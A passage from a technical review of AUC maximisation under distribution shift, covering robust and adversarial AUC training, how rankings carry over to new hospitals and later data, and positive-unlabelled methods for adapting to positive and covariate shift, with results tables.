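The same experiments give little support to the argument for separate budgets. Dai and colleagues point to CIFAR-10, where separate budgets did better in six of the eight corrupted settings. But over all 30 settings, separate budgets did better in only 16, and the average difference was 0.04 points. A plausible reason is that ten gradient steps never move an image as far as the worked example assumes. The example also places every member of a class at a single point, while real images are far more spread out.

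Part of the gain comes from robust training in general and doesn't need an AUC loss. GLOT, a robust method with no AUC loss, reached 88.2 on corrupted vehicles with ResNet32, within 0.3 points of the best AUC version. On CIFAR-10 at 20% positives, the best robust method without an AUC loss reached 88.4, against 90.6 for robust AUC training. The kind of robustness also matters. AUCDRO, which applies DRO to partial AUC, concentrates on the hardest existing examples instead of altering the images, and it scored below cross-entropy on all six corrupted Tiny-ImageNet tasks.

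The radius ε is hardest to choose when positives are rarest. At a prevalence of 10% or more, a larger ε raised AUC on corrupted images, but at lower prevalence training was unstable and the trend was unclear. At 1%, the best results came from lowering the penalty λ most slowly, which keeps the altered images close to the originals for much of training. This resembles a warm-up, because the model first learns from nearly clean images.

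Dai and colleagues also prove that the worst-case loss on new data exceeds the training objective by an amount that shrinks as the training set grows. The positives' term in their bound is proportional to p/√n₊, which is small when positives are rare, but the min-max loss is also scaled by p(1 − p) relative to the pairwise loss. Dividing by that factor gives a term of roughly 1/√n₊, so robust training needs as many positives as other AUC training does.

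### The linear case

The effect of the worst case is easier to see in an earlier model, from Ma and Lejeune's *A Distributionally Robust Area Under Curve Maximization Model* (2020). It uses a linear scorer f(x) = w·x, the pairwise hinge loss and a Wasserstein ball whose transport cost grows with distance rather than squared distance. The ball surrounds the positive-negative pairs, so the worst case can alter the same positive example differently in different pairs. No real shift can do that, so the model is somewhat more pessimistic than it needs to be.

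If pairs can move anywhere, the worst-case loss has a simple form:

$$\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i,j}\max(0,\,1-m_{ij})\;+\;\epsilon\,\max_k |w_k|.$$

Distance here is the sum of the changes in all features. For a given distance d, changing only the feature with the largest weight therefore reduces a pair's margin the most, by d times that weight. Robustness amounts to a penalty on the largest weight, which discourages the model from relying on any single feature. Ma and Lejeune also add the usual penalty on the length of w.

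The other version only reweights the existing pairs, and its number of constraints grows very quickly with the number of training examples. Sixty examples, half of them positive, make 900 pairs and require 1,620,001 constraints.

Ma and Lejeune tested both versions on five datasets with 270 to 1,372 examples. In each of 100 runs they trained on 60 examples and tested on the rest, then compared the average AUC of each method's ten worst runs. On diabetes data, the reweighting version averaged 0.735 in those runs, the moving version 0.728 and the same hinge model without robustness 0.707. On heart disease data, the figures were 0.833, 0.835 and 0.822. Over all 100 runs, the average AUC rose by at most 0.006, and on two of the five datasets it did not rise.

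These runs contain no distribution shift, because each test set comes from the same source as its training set. They show that the penalty protects against an unlucky small sample, which is a milder problem. Ma and Lejeune also tuned the settings by cross-validation on each whole dataset, including examples later used for testing, and the robust models had one more setting to tune.

The hinge-type bound of Luo and colleagues also covers the worst case, but only over datasets with the same mean and covariance, so it may not hold if either changes.

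### Adversarial attacks on a ranking

Adversarial training prepares a model for deliberate attacks, in which someone changes an image too slightly for people to notice but enough to mislead the model. Each image has its own limit, usually a maximum change to any pixel, rather than sharing one budget with the others. *AdAUC* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applied adversarial training to AUC maximisation.

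An attack that lowers a model's accuracy does not necessarily lower its AUC. In an illustration from Hou and colleagues, an attack lowers accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6 but raises AUC from 0.714 to 0.762, because it moves examples to the wrong side of the threshold while improving their order. Training a model on such attacks would not protect its ranking of examples.

Like Dai and colleagues, they start from the min-max form and face the same four nested problems. They subtract a multiple γ of the squared length of the attacked input from the loss, rather than settling for an upper bound. If γ is large enough, the modified loss is concave in the attack, and its nested problems can be reordered without changing the answer. For a deep network, however, there is no practical way to know how large γ must be. Training begins with weak attacks and moves to stronger ones.

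Hou and colleagues tested a larger network, WideResNet-28, on three datasets with about one positive for every nine negatives. Each cell lists the AUC on clean images, then the AUC under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 0.726 / 0.008 | 0.638 / 0.012 | 0.974 / 0.000 |
| CE, adversarial | 0.683 / 0.438 | 0.620 / 0.271 | 0.955 / 0.882 |
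| AUC | 0.789 / 0.074 | 0.646 / 0.131 | 0.990 / 0.403 |
| AUC, adversarial | 0.753 / 0.529 | 0.631 / 0.412 | 0.985 / 0.931 |

Adversarial AUC training beat adversarial cross-entropy training on every dataset, with and without the attack. It lowered clean AUC by between 0.005 and 0.036 compared with ordinary AUC training.

However, a model that gives every input the same score has an AUC of 0.5, and no attack can lower it. The attacked AUC of 0.529 on CIFAR-10 is barely better than that, and 0.412 on CIFAR-100 is worse. The ranking remains good under attack only on MNIST.

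Even these figures may be too optimistic. For the model given ordinary AUC training on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack left an AUC of 0.074, while a simpler attack of 20 gradient steps left 0.006. AutoAttack combines several attacks and should lower the AUC at least as much as the simpler one. It likely fell short because its methods search for misclassified images rather than misordered pairs.

Later work on adversarial training with rare classes has mostly not used AUC. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports that adversarial training can leave rare classes less robust than ordinary training does, and proposes learning from a second model trained on a balanced subset. *TAET* (2025) uses cross-entropy in the early stage of adversarial training, which is another case where warm-up helps when positives are few.

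### New hospitals and later dates

Artificial noise and blur are easy to test, but most deployed models face natural changes. The results below show how well rankings carry over to new data, but none compares an AUC loss with cross-entropy.

For chest X-rays, the change in AUC on new data varies widely between studies. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports on two networks trained on NIH images. The average AUC of one, a DenseNet-121, fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 on eight findings that the NIH data share with CheXpert. It rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on ten findings in the VinDr-CXR dataset.

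The rise probably reflects better labels more than better ranking. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, whereas several readers agreed on the VinDr-CXR labels. If the true AUC were 0.893 on both datasets and the NIH mistakes were random within each class, a signal π − π′ of 0.84 would lower the measured NIH AUC to 0.829.

Thresholds transferred much worse than rankings. On CheXpert, a threshold chosen on NIH data detected 0.8% of the patients with fluid in the lungs, down from 42.4%, although the AUC for that finding was still above 0.82.

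*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found much larger losses. Models trained on CheXpert lost about 0.2 to 0.3 of their AUC on other collections, and up to 0.41 of their AUPRC. This study also used CheXpert and the NIH images (under the name ChestX-ray14), so the choice of collections alone does not explain the larger losses.

Results on data from later dates are also mixed. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.977 on validation data and 0.853 on transactions from a later period. Average precision fell from 0.925 to 0.537. The share of fraud also fell over time, which lowers average precision by itself but cannot explain the drop in AUC. For credit risk, *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision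 Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports AUCs between 0.612 and 0.659, which were no worse on later data than on data from the training period. The predicted probabilities did become less accurate, and their average squared error, the Brier score, was almost 0.05 higher on the later data.

A drop like the one in fraud detection could come from a positive shift, with new kinds of fraud. Robust training with separate budgets is poorly suited to that case. Suppose 1% of examples are positive and half of them move a distance of 1, far enough to look like something new. Under a single budget, this shift has size 0.01 × ½ = 0.005, so even a small ball includes it. Under separate budgets its size is 0.5, so a ball of the same radius leaves it out. Limiting how far the rare class can move keeps impossible examples out of training, but it also assumes that future positives will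 look much like past ones.

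## Adapting to a known shift with unlabelled data

Robust training prepares a model for unseen shifts. But a team often has unlabelled data from where it will use the model, such as this month's network traffic or X-rays from a new hospital. If the team also knows which kind of shift occurred, it can estimate the AUC on that data without labels and train the model to maximise the estimate.

The methods all use the same arithmetic. Let A(S, T) be the probability that a random example from set S outscores a random example from set T, with ties counting one half. For positives P and negatives N, the AUC is A(P, N). For every scorer, A(S, S) = ½, and if T is a mixture, A(S, T) is the weighted average of the values of A between S and each part of T.

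### Training without labelled negatives

Labelled negatives are scarce in some fields. Public blocklists supply examples of malicious traffic, for instance, but privacy rules often keep ordinary users' traffic out of reach. Let U be unlabelled data with a share p of positives. Using U in place of the negatives turns the noisy-AUC equation into

$$A(P,U) = \tfrac{p}{2} + (1-p)\,A(P,N).$$

Suppose a fraction p = 0.1 of the unlabelled examples are positive, and a labelled positive outscores a random unlabelled example 86% of the time. The AUC is then (0.86 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.90. Calculating the AUC this way requires knowing p, but training does not if the loss is symmetric, because a symmetric loss has a constant average over pairs from a single set.

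In theory, replacing labelled negatives with unlabelled examples loosens the error bound only slightly when positives are rare. In the bound of Sakai and colleagues, the replacement multiplies the sampling term by about (1 + p)/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence of positives, provided that the unlabelled examples outnumber the labelled positives. This factor is 1.22 at 10% prevalence and 1.02 at 1%.

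### The estimator for positive shift

Under positive shift, only the positives change. Let U* and P* be the unlabelled data and the positives in the test population, and p* its prevalence. The goal is A(P*, N), but nobody has labelled any example from P* or N. Kumagai and colleagues get around this in two steps:

1. The test positives are the test mixture minus its negatives. Since A(N, N) = ½, this gives A(U*, N) = p\*A(P*, N) + (1 − p*)/2.
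2. The negatives are the training mixture minus its positives, so A(U*, U) = pA(U*, P) + (1 − p)A(U*, N).

Together these give

$$A(P^*,N) = \frac{1}{p^*}\left[\frac{A(U^*,U) - p\,A(U^*,P)}{1-p} - \frac{1-p^*}{2}\right].$$

Only A(U*, U) − pA(U*, P) depends on the scorer, so training maximises this difference. Training requires the training prevalence p but not the test prevalence p*, which is needed only to convert the result into an AUC or choose a threshold. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) describes a method called PURR that minimises classification error under the same shift and needs both p and p*.

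In the earlier intrusion example, half of all attacks became a new kind that looked like traffic of type 3. If attacks make up 10% of the training traffic and 20% of the new traffic, the difference is 0.444 for the old ranking and 0.525 for the best new one. The formula converts these to the true AUCs of 0.464 and 0.914.

The signal is much weaker than the change in AUC because the difference changes by only p\*(1 − p) times as much. The 0.45 gap in AUC shrinks to 0.081 here, and would shrink to 0.004 at a test prevalence of 1%. With 5,000 examples in each set, the standard error of A(U\*, U) is about 0.006 for a scorer that does not separate U from U\*.

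A team with many labelled training negatives can measure A(U*, N) directly, without knowing the prevalence. If instead the negatives change and the positives stay the same, maximising A(P, U*) is enough.

### Results under positive shift

Kumagai and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets whose test data included new kinds of positive. On CIFAR-10, for example, the labelled positives were all aeroplanes, but the test positives also included cars, ships and trucks. Each run used 10 labelled positives, 5,000 unlabelled training images and 5,000 unlabelled test images, with a training prevalence of 10%. The table gives the mean test AUC over eight runs. "Training data only" means maximising A(P, U), and the cross-entropy baseline treats all unlabelled training images as negatives. PURR received the true test prevalence.

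| Dataset and test prevalence | Positive-shift method | Training data only | CE | PURR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10% | 0.723 | 0.801 | 0.796 | 0.815 |
| MNIST, 30% | 0.902 | 0.800 | 0.796 | 0.914 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10% | 0.787 | 0.937 | 0.932 | 0.920 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30% | 0.960 | 0.938 | 0.930 | 0.961 |
| SVHN (house numbers), 10% | 0.554 | 0.518 | 0.504 | 0.511 |
| SVHN, 30% | 0.736 | 0.518 | 0.503 | 0.519 |
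| CIFAR-10, 10% | 0.727 | 0.749 | 0.682 | 0.434 |
| CIFAR-10, 30% | 0.874 | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.710 |

At 30% prevalence, adapting scored between 2 and 22 points higher than using the training data alone, but at 10% it scored lower on three of the four datasets. Kumagai and colleagues count their method as best or tied in 11 of 12 settings, because a paired test found no significant difference in most of the cases where it trailed. With eight runs and a standard deviation of about 0.09, that test could easily miss a real drop in performance.

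The method did better when the training mixture was cleaner. With a training prevalence of 1%, it beat AUC maximisation on the training data alone in all 12 settings. It also tolerates errors in p. Estimates of p from the data ranged from 0.077 to 0.146, where the true value was 0.1, and using them changed the average AUC by at most 0.022.

None of these experiments had a test prevalence below 10%. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Positive-unlabeled AUC Maximization under Covariate Shift*, later ran the positive-shift method at 1% prevalence in both populations and with no shift, so the method's assumption held. Low prevalence alone was enough to make it fail, with scores of 0.562 on MNIST and 0.519 on CIFAR-10, while maximising A(P, U) scored 0.938 and 0.867.

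Overfitting is another problem. The test mixture contains negatives, which no scorer can rank above other negatives, so the true loss has a minimum above zero. During training the estimated loss fell below that minimum, and the test AUC then tended to stall or get worse. The derivation doesn't require p*, but knowing it often helps because training can then keep the estimated loss from falling below the minimum. This raised the average AUC from 0.827 to 0.885 on MNIST and from 0.879 to 0.954 on Fashion-MNIST, but lowered it from 0.650 to 0.572 on SVHN.

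### Two estimators for covariate shift

The standard correction for covariate shift gives each input x an importance weight w(x), which is its frequency in the test population divided by its frequency in training. It weights each positive-negative pair by the product of the two inputs' weights. The weighted training positives then have the same distribution as the test positives, and likewise for the negatives.

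Unlabelled data can again stand in for the negatives. Among pairs of two positives, each pair occurs in both orders with the same weight, so a symmetric loss adds up to a constant. This gives a training-side estimator, which compares weighted positives with weighted unlabelled training data. But weighted training data has the same distribution as test data, so a test-side estimator can compare the weighted positives with the unlabelled test data directly. Kumagai and colleagues minimise a blend of the two:

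$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x_+\in P,\;x\in U}\big[w(x_+)\,w(x)\,\ell(f(x_+)-f(x))\big] + (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{x_+\in P,\;x'\in U^*}\big[w(x_+)\,\ell(f(x_+)-f(x'))\big].$$

Neither estimator requires a class share, and the two are equal on average when the weights are exact. The training-side estimator uses the test data only to estimate the weights, while the test-side estimator also trains on it and needs one estimated weight per pair instead of two. β is chosen using validation data. Small values, which favour the test-side estimator, tended to work better on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and large values on Fashion-MNIST.

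The earlier model could rank x = 0, 1 and 2 only upward or downward, and it learned the upward ranking, which is wrong for the test population. The exact weights for the three values are 0.22, 1 and 4.5, and with them both estimators favour the downward ranking. The weighting also reduces precision. A positive at x = 2 counts 20 times as much as one at x = 0, so 50 labelled positives give only about as much precision as 25 equally weighted ones.

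To limit such extremes, Kumagai and colleagues divide the test density by an even blend of the test and training densities, which caps the weights at 2. In the example, the weights become 0.36, 1 and 1.64. The training-side estimator again favours the upward ranking, which is wrong, while the test-side estimator still favours the downward one. The cap therefore reduces noise but adds bias, and the two estimators can be biased in different directions.

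Estimating the weights is hard for images. Kumagai and colleagues alternate between updating the weights and the classifier, using shared features for both. This raised the average AUC on SVHN from 0.608 to 0.690 compared with estimating the weights once beforehand, but made a difference of one point or less on the other three datasets.

### Results under covariate shift

In the experiments, 90% of the training images came from one group of classes and 90% of the test images came from another. Each run used 50 labelled positives, 3,000 unlabelled training images and 3,000 unlabelled test images. The table gives AUCs averaged over prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%, and prevalence was always the same in the training and test populations.

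| Dataset | Both estimators, weighted | Training data only, unweighted | Positives against test data, unweighted | Positive-shift method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.804 | 0.787 | 0.799 | 0.460 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.907 | 0.908 | 0.874 | 0.694 |
| SVHN | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.700 | 0.249 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.886 | 0.874 | 0.877 | 0.466 |

The weighted method beat AUC maximisation on the training data alone by 4.3 points on average, but almost all of that gain came from SVHN. On SVHN, comparing the labelled positives with the unlabelled test images without any weights did slightly better than the weighted method. Averaged over all four datasets, the weighted method beat the unweighted one by 0.9 points, so most of the benefit came from training on the test data rather than from the weights.

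In a larger experiment, Kumagai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell sweet foods from main dishes, using 2,500 labelled positives. The weighted method averaged an AUC of 0.588, compared with 0.582 for the method that used only training data. On hospital readmissions, the weighted method scored 0.694 and the training-data-only method 0.700. The weighted method is at least safe when there is no shift, since it then stayed within about a point of training-data-only AUC maximisation on all four image datasets.

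### Positives that are not a random sample

The methods so far assume that the labelled positives are a random sample of all training positives. Blocklists break this assumption because they mostly contain well-known attacks. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* corrects for this bias when each labelled positive comes with a confidence, an estimate of η(x).

Let η(x) be the probability that an input x is positive, and u(x) the probability that it carries a label. The method weights each labelled positive by η(x)/u(x) and compares it with all the data. Suppose two kinds of input are both certain to be attacks, but 18% of the first kind carry labels and only 2% of the second. Each labelled example of the second kind then counts nine times as much as one of the first. The method does not need to know the proportion of positives in the data.

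The confidence can be inaccurate as long as it increases with η(x). Among labelled examples, x appears in proportion to u(x) times its overall frequency, so dividing by u(x) restores that frequency. If the confidence is h(η(x)) for some increasing function h, also weighting by the confidence makes the weighted positives h(η(x)) times as common as the same inputs in the whole population, up to a constant. The best ranking therefore orders inputs by h(η(x)), which is the same order as η(x).

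Errors in u(x) are more dangerous because the method must estimate it from few labelled positives. Multiplying every estimate by the same constant does no harm. If the estimates are off by up to 20% in either direction, the best ranking can reverse only pairs of inputs whose η values differ by a factor of 1.5 or less. But the general error bound divides the error in u by the smallest estimate the method allows, 0.01, so at 5% prevalence an error of 0.001 could add 0.21 to the AUC risk.

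The experiments used 5,000 examples, with prevalences from 5% to 20%. They had 25 to 100 labelled positives, 90% of which came from a favoured subset. The table gives mean test AUCs for three of the methods. The "No confidence" method sets every confidence to 1 but still divides by u(x).

| Dataset | With confidence | No confidence | Ignoring the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.883 |
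| Fashion-MNIST | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.941 |
| SVHN | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.670 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.864 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| Diabetes | 0.734 | 0.693 | 0.717 |
| Hypertension | 0.551 | 0.529 | 0.540 |

Correcting for the bias using confidence scored 0.9 points higher on average than ignoring the bias. On all six datasets, correcting without confidence did worse than not correcting, which suggests that the estimates of u(x) add considerable noise.

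The confidence values also came from a classifier trained on 10,000 fully labelled examples, twice as many as in the main training set. A team with that many labels could train on them directly. The gain from human confidence is uncertain. On two datasets where the confidence came from annotators' votes, the method scored 0.599 and 0.829, compared with 0.581 and 0.832 for ignoring the bias.

### Partial AUC from positives and unlabelled data

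Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-Unlabeled Data*, deal with applications that can tolerate only a few false alarms. Training for partial AUC has to find the threshold above which, say, 10% of negatives score. Without labelled negatives, the false positive rate at a threshold t is

$$\mathrm{FPR}(t) = \frac{\text{share of unlabelled above } t \;-\; p\cdot(\text{share of positives above } t)}{1-p}.$$

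Suppose that a proportion p = 0.1 of the unlabelled examples are positive, and that 16% of the unlabelled examples and 70% of the positives score above a threshold. The false positive rate at that threshold is (0.16 − 0.1 × 0.7) / 0.9 = 10%. Treating the unlabelled examples as negatives would give 16%, and training would then concentrate on the wrong examples.

This method needs p even with a symmetric loss. The threshold applies to only one example in each pair, so comparing positives with positives no longer gives a constant, and that term must be subtracted.

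Kumagai and colleagues tested the method on eight main datasets with 30 to 100 labelled positives, 5,000 unlabelled examples and prevalences of 10% and 20%. Its partial AUC for false positive rates up to 10% averaged 2.6 points higher than that from maximising full AUC on the same data, and 1.8 points higher than that of an earlier method that treats the unlabelled examples in a chosen range of ranks as negatives. When the true prevalence was 20%, estimates of it ranged from 10% to 38%, but using them instead of the true value changed the partial AUC for false positive rates up to 20% by less than 0.02 on every dataset. The method assumes no distribution shift.

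### When nobody knows the kind of shift

Unlabelled data cannot always show which kind of shift occurred. In the intrusion example, type 3 makes up 4.5% of the training traffic and 14% of the new traffic. If the shift is positive, the extra traffic is new attacks, and type 3 belongs at the top of the ranking. If it is covariate, type 3 is as harmless as it was in training and belongs at the bottom. The labelled positives and both sets of unlabelled data are the same in both cases.

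| What really happened | AUC of the ranking for positive shift | AUC of the ranking for covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Positive shift | 0.914 | 0.464 |
| Covariate shift | 0.762 | 0.917 |

Labelling a dozen type 3 connections would distinguish positive shift from covariate shift, because about 71% of type 3 connections are attacks under positive shift and none are under covariate shift. Collecting more unlabelled traffic would not distinguish the two.

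The positive-shift method failed in the covariate-shift experiments for a similar reason. The negatives had changed and made up at least 90% of the test data, so the objective mostly rewarded distinguishing new negatives from old ones. This explains why the method failed, but not why its AUC on SVHN was as low as 0.249.

Detecting a shift is a separate problem from adapting to it. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) applies positive-unlabelled learning to detection, for example with 1,000 labelled ImageNet pictures and 14,000 unlabelled ones, half of which are shifted. Such a detector can find unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't show whether they belong to the positive class in the original classification task.

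Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-weighted Positive-unlabeled Learning for Distribution Shift Adaptation*, do not assume any particular kind of shift. Their method needs labelled positives from both the training and test populations, and it trains an ordinary classifier rather than maximising AUC.

All of these methods also need the test data before training ends. On all four datasets in the positive-shift experiments, adapting with 100 unlabelled test images was worse than ignoring the shift. With 500 images, which included 50 to 150 unlabelled positives, it was better on three. The signal shrinks in proportion to the test prevalence, but sampling noise shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so a prevalence of 1% would take roughly 100 times as many unlabelled examples as one of 10%. By the time a team has collected that many, a fast-changing class such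 as network attacks may have shifted again.
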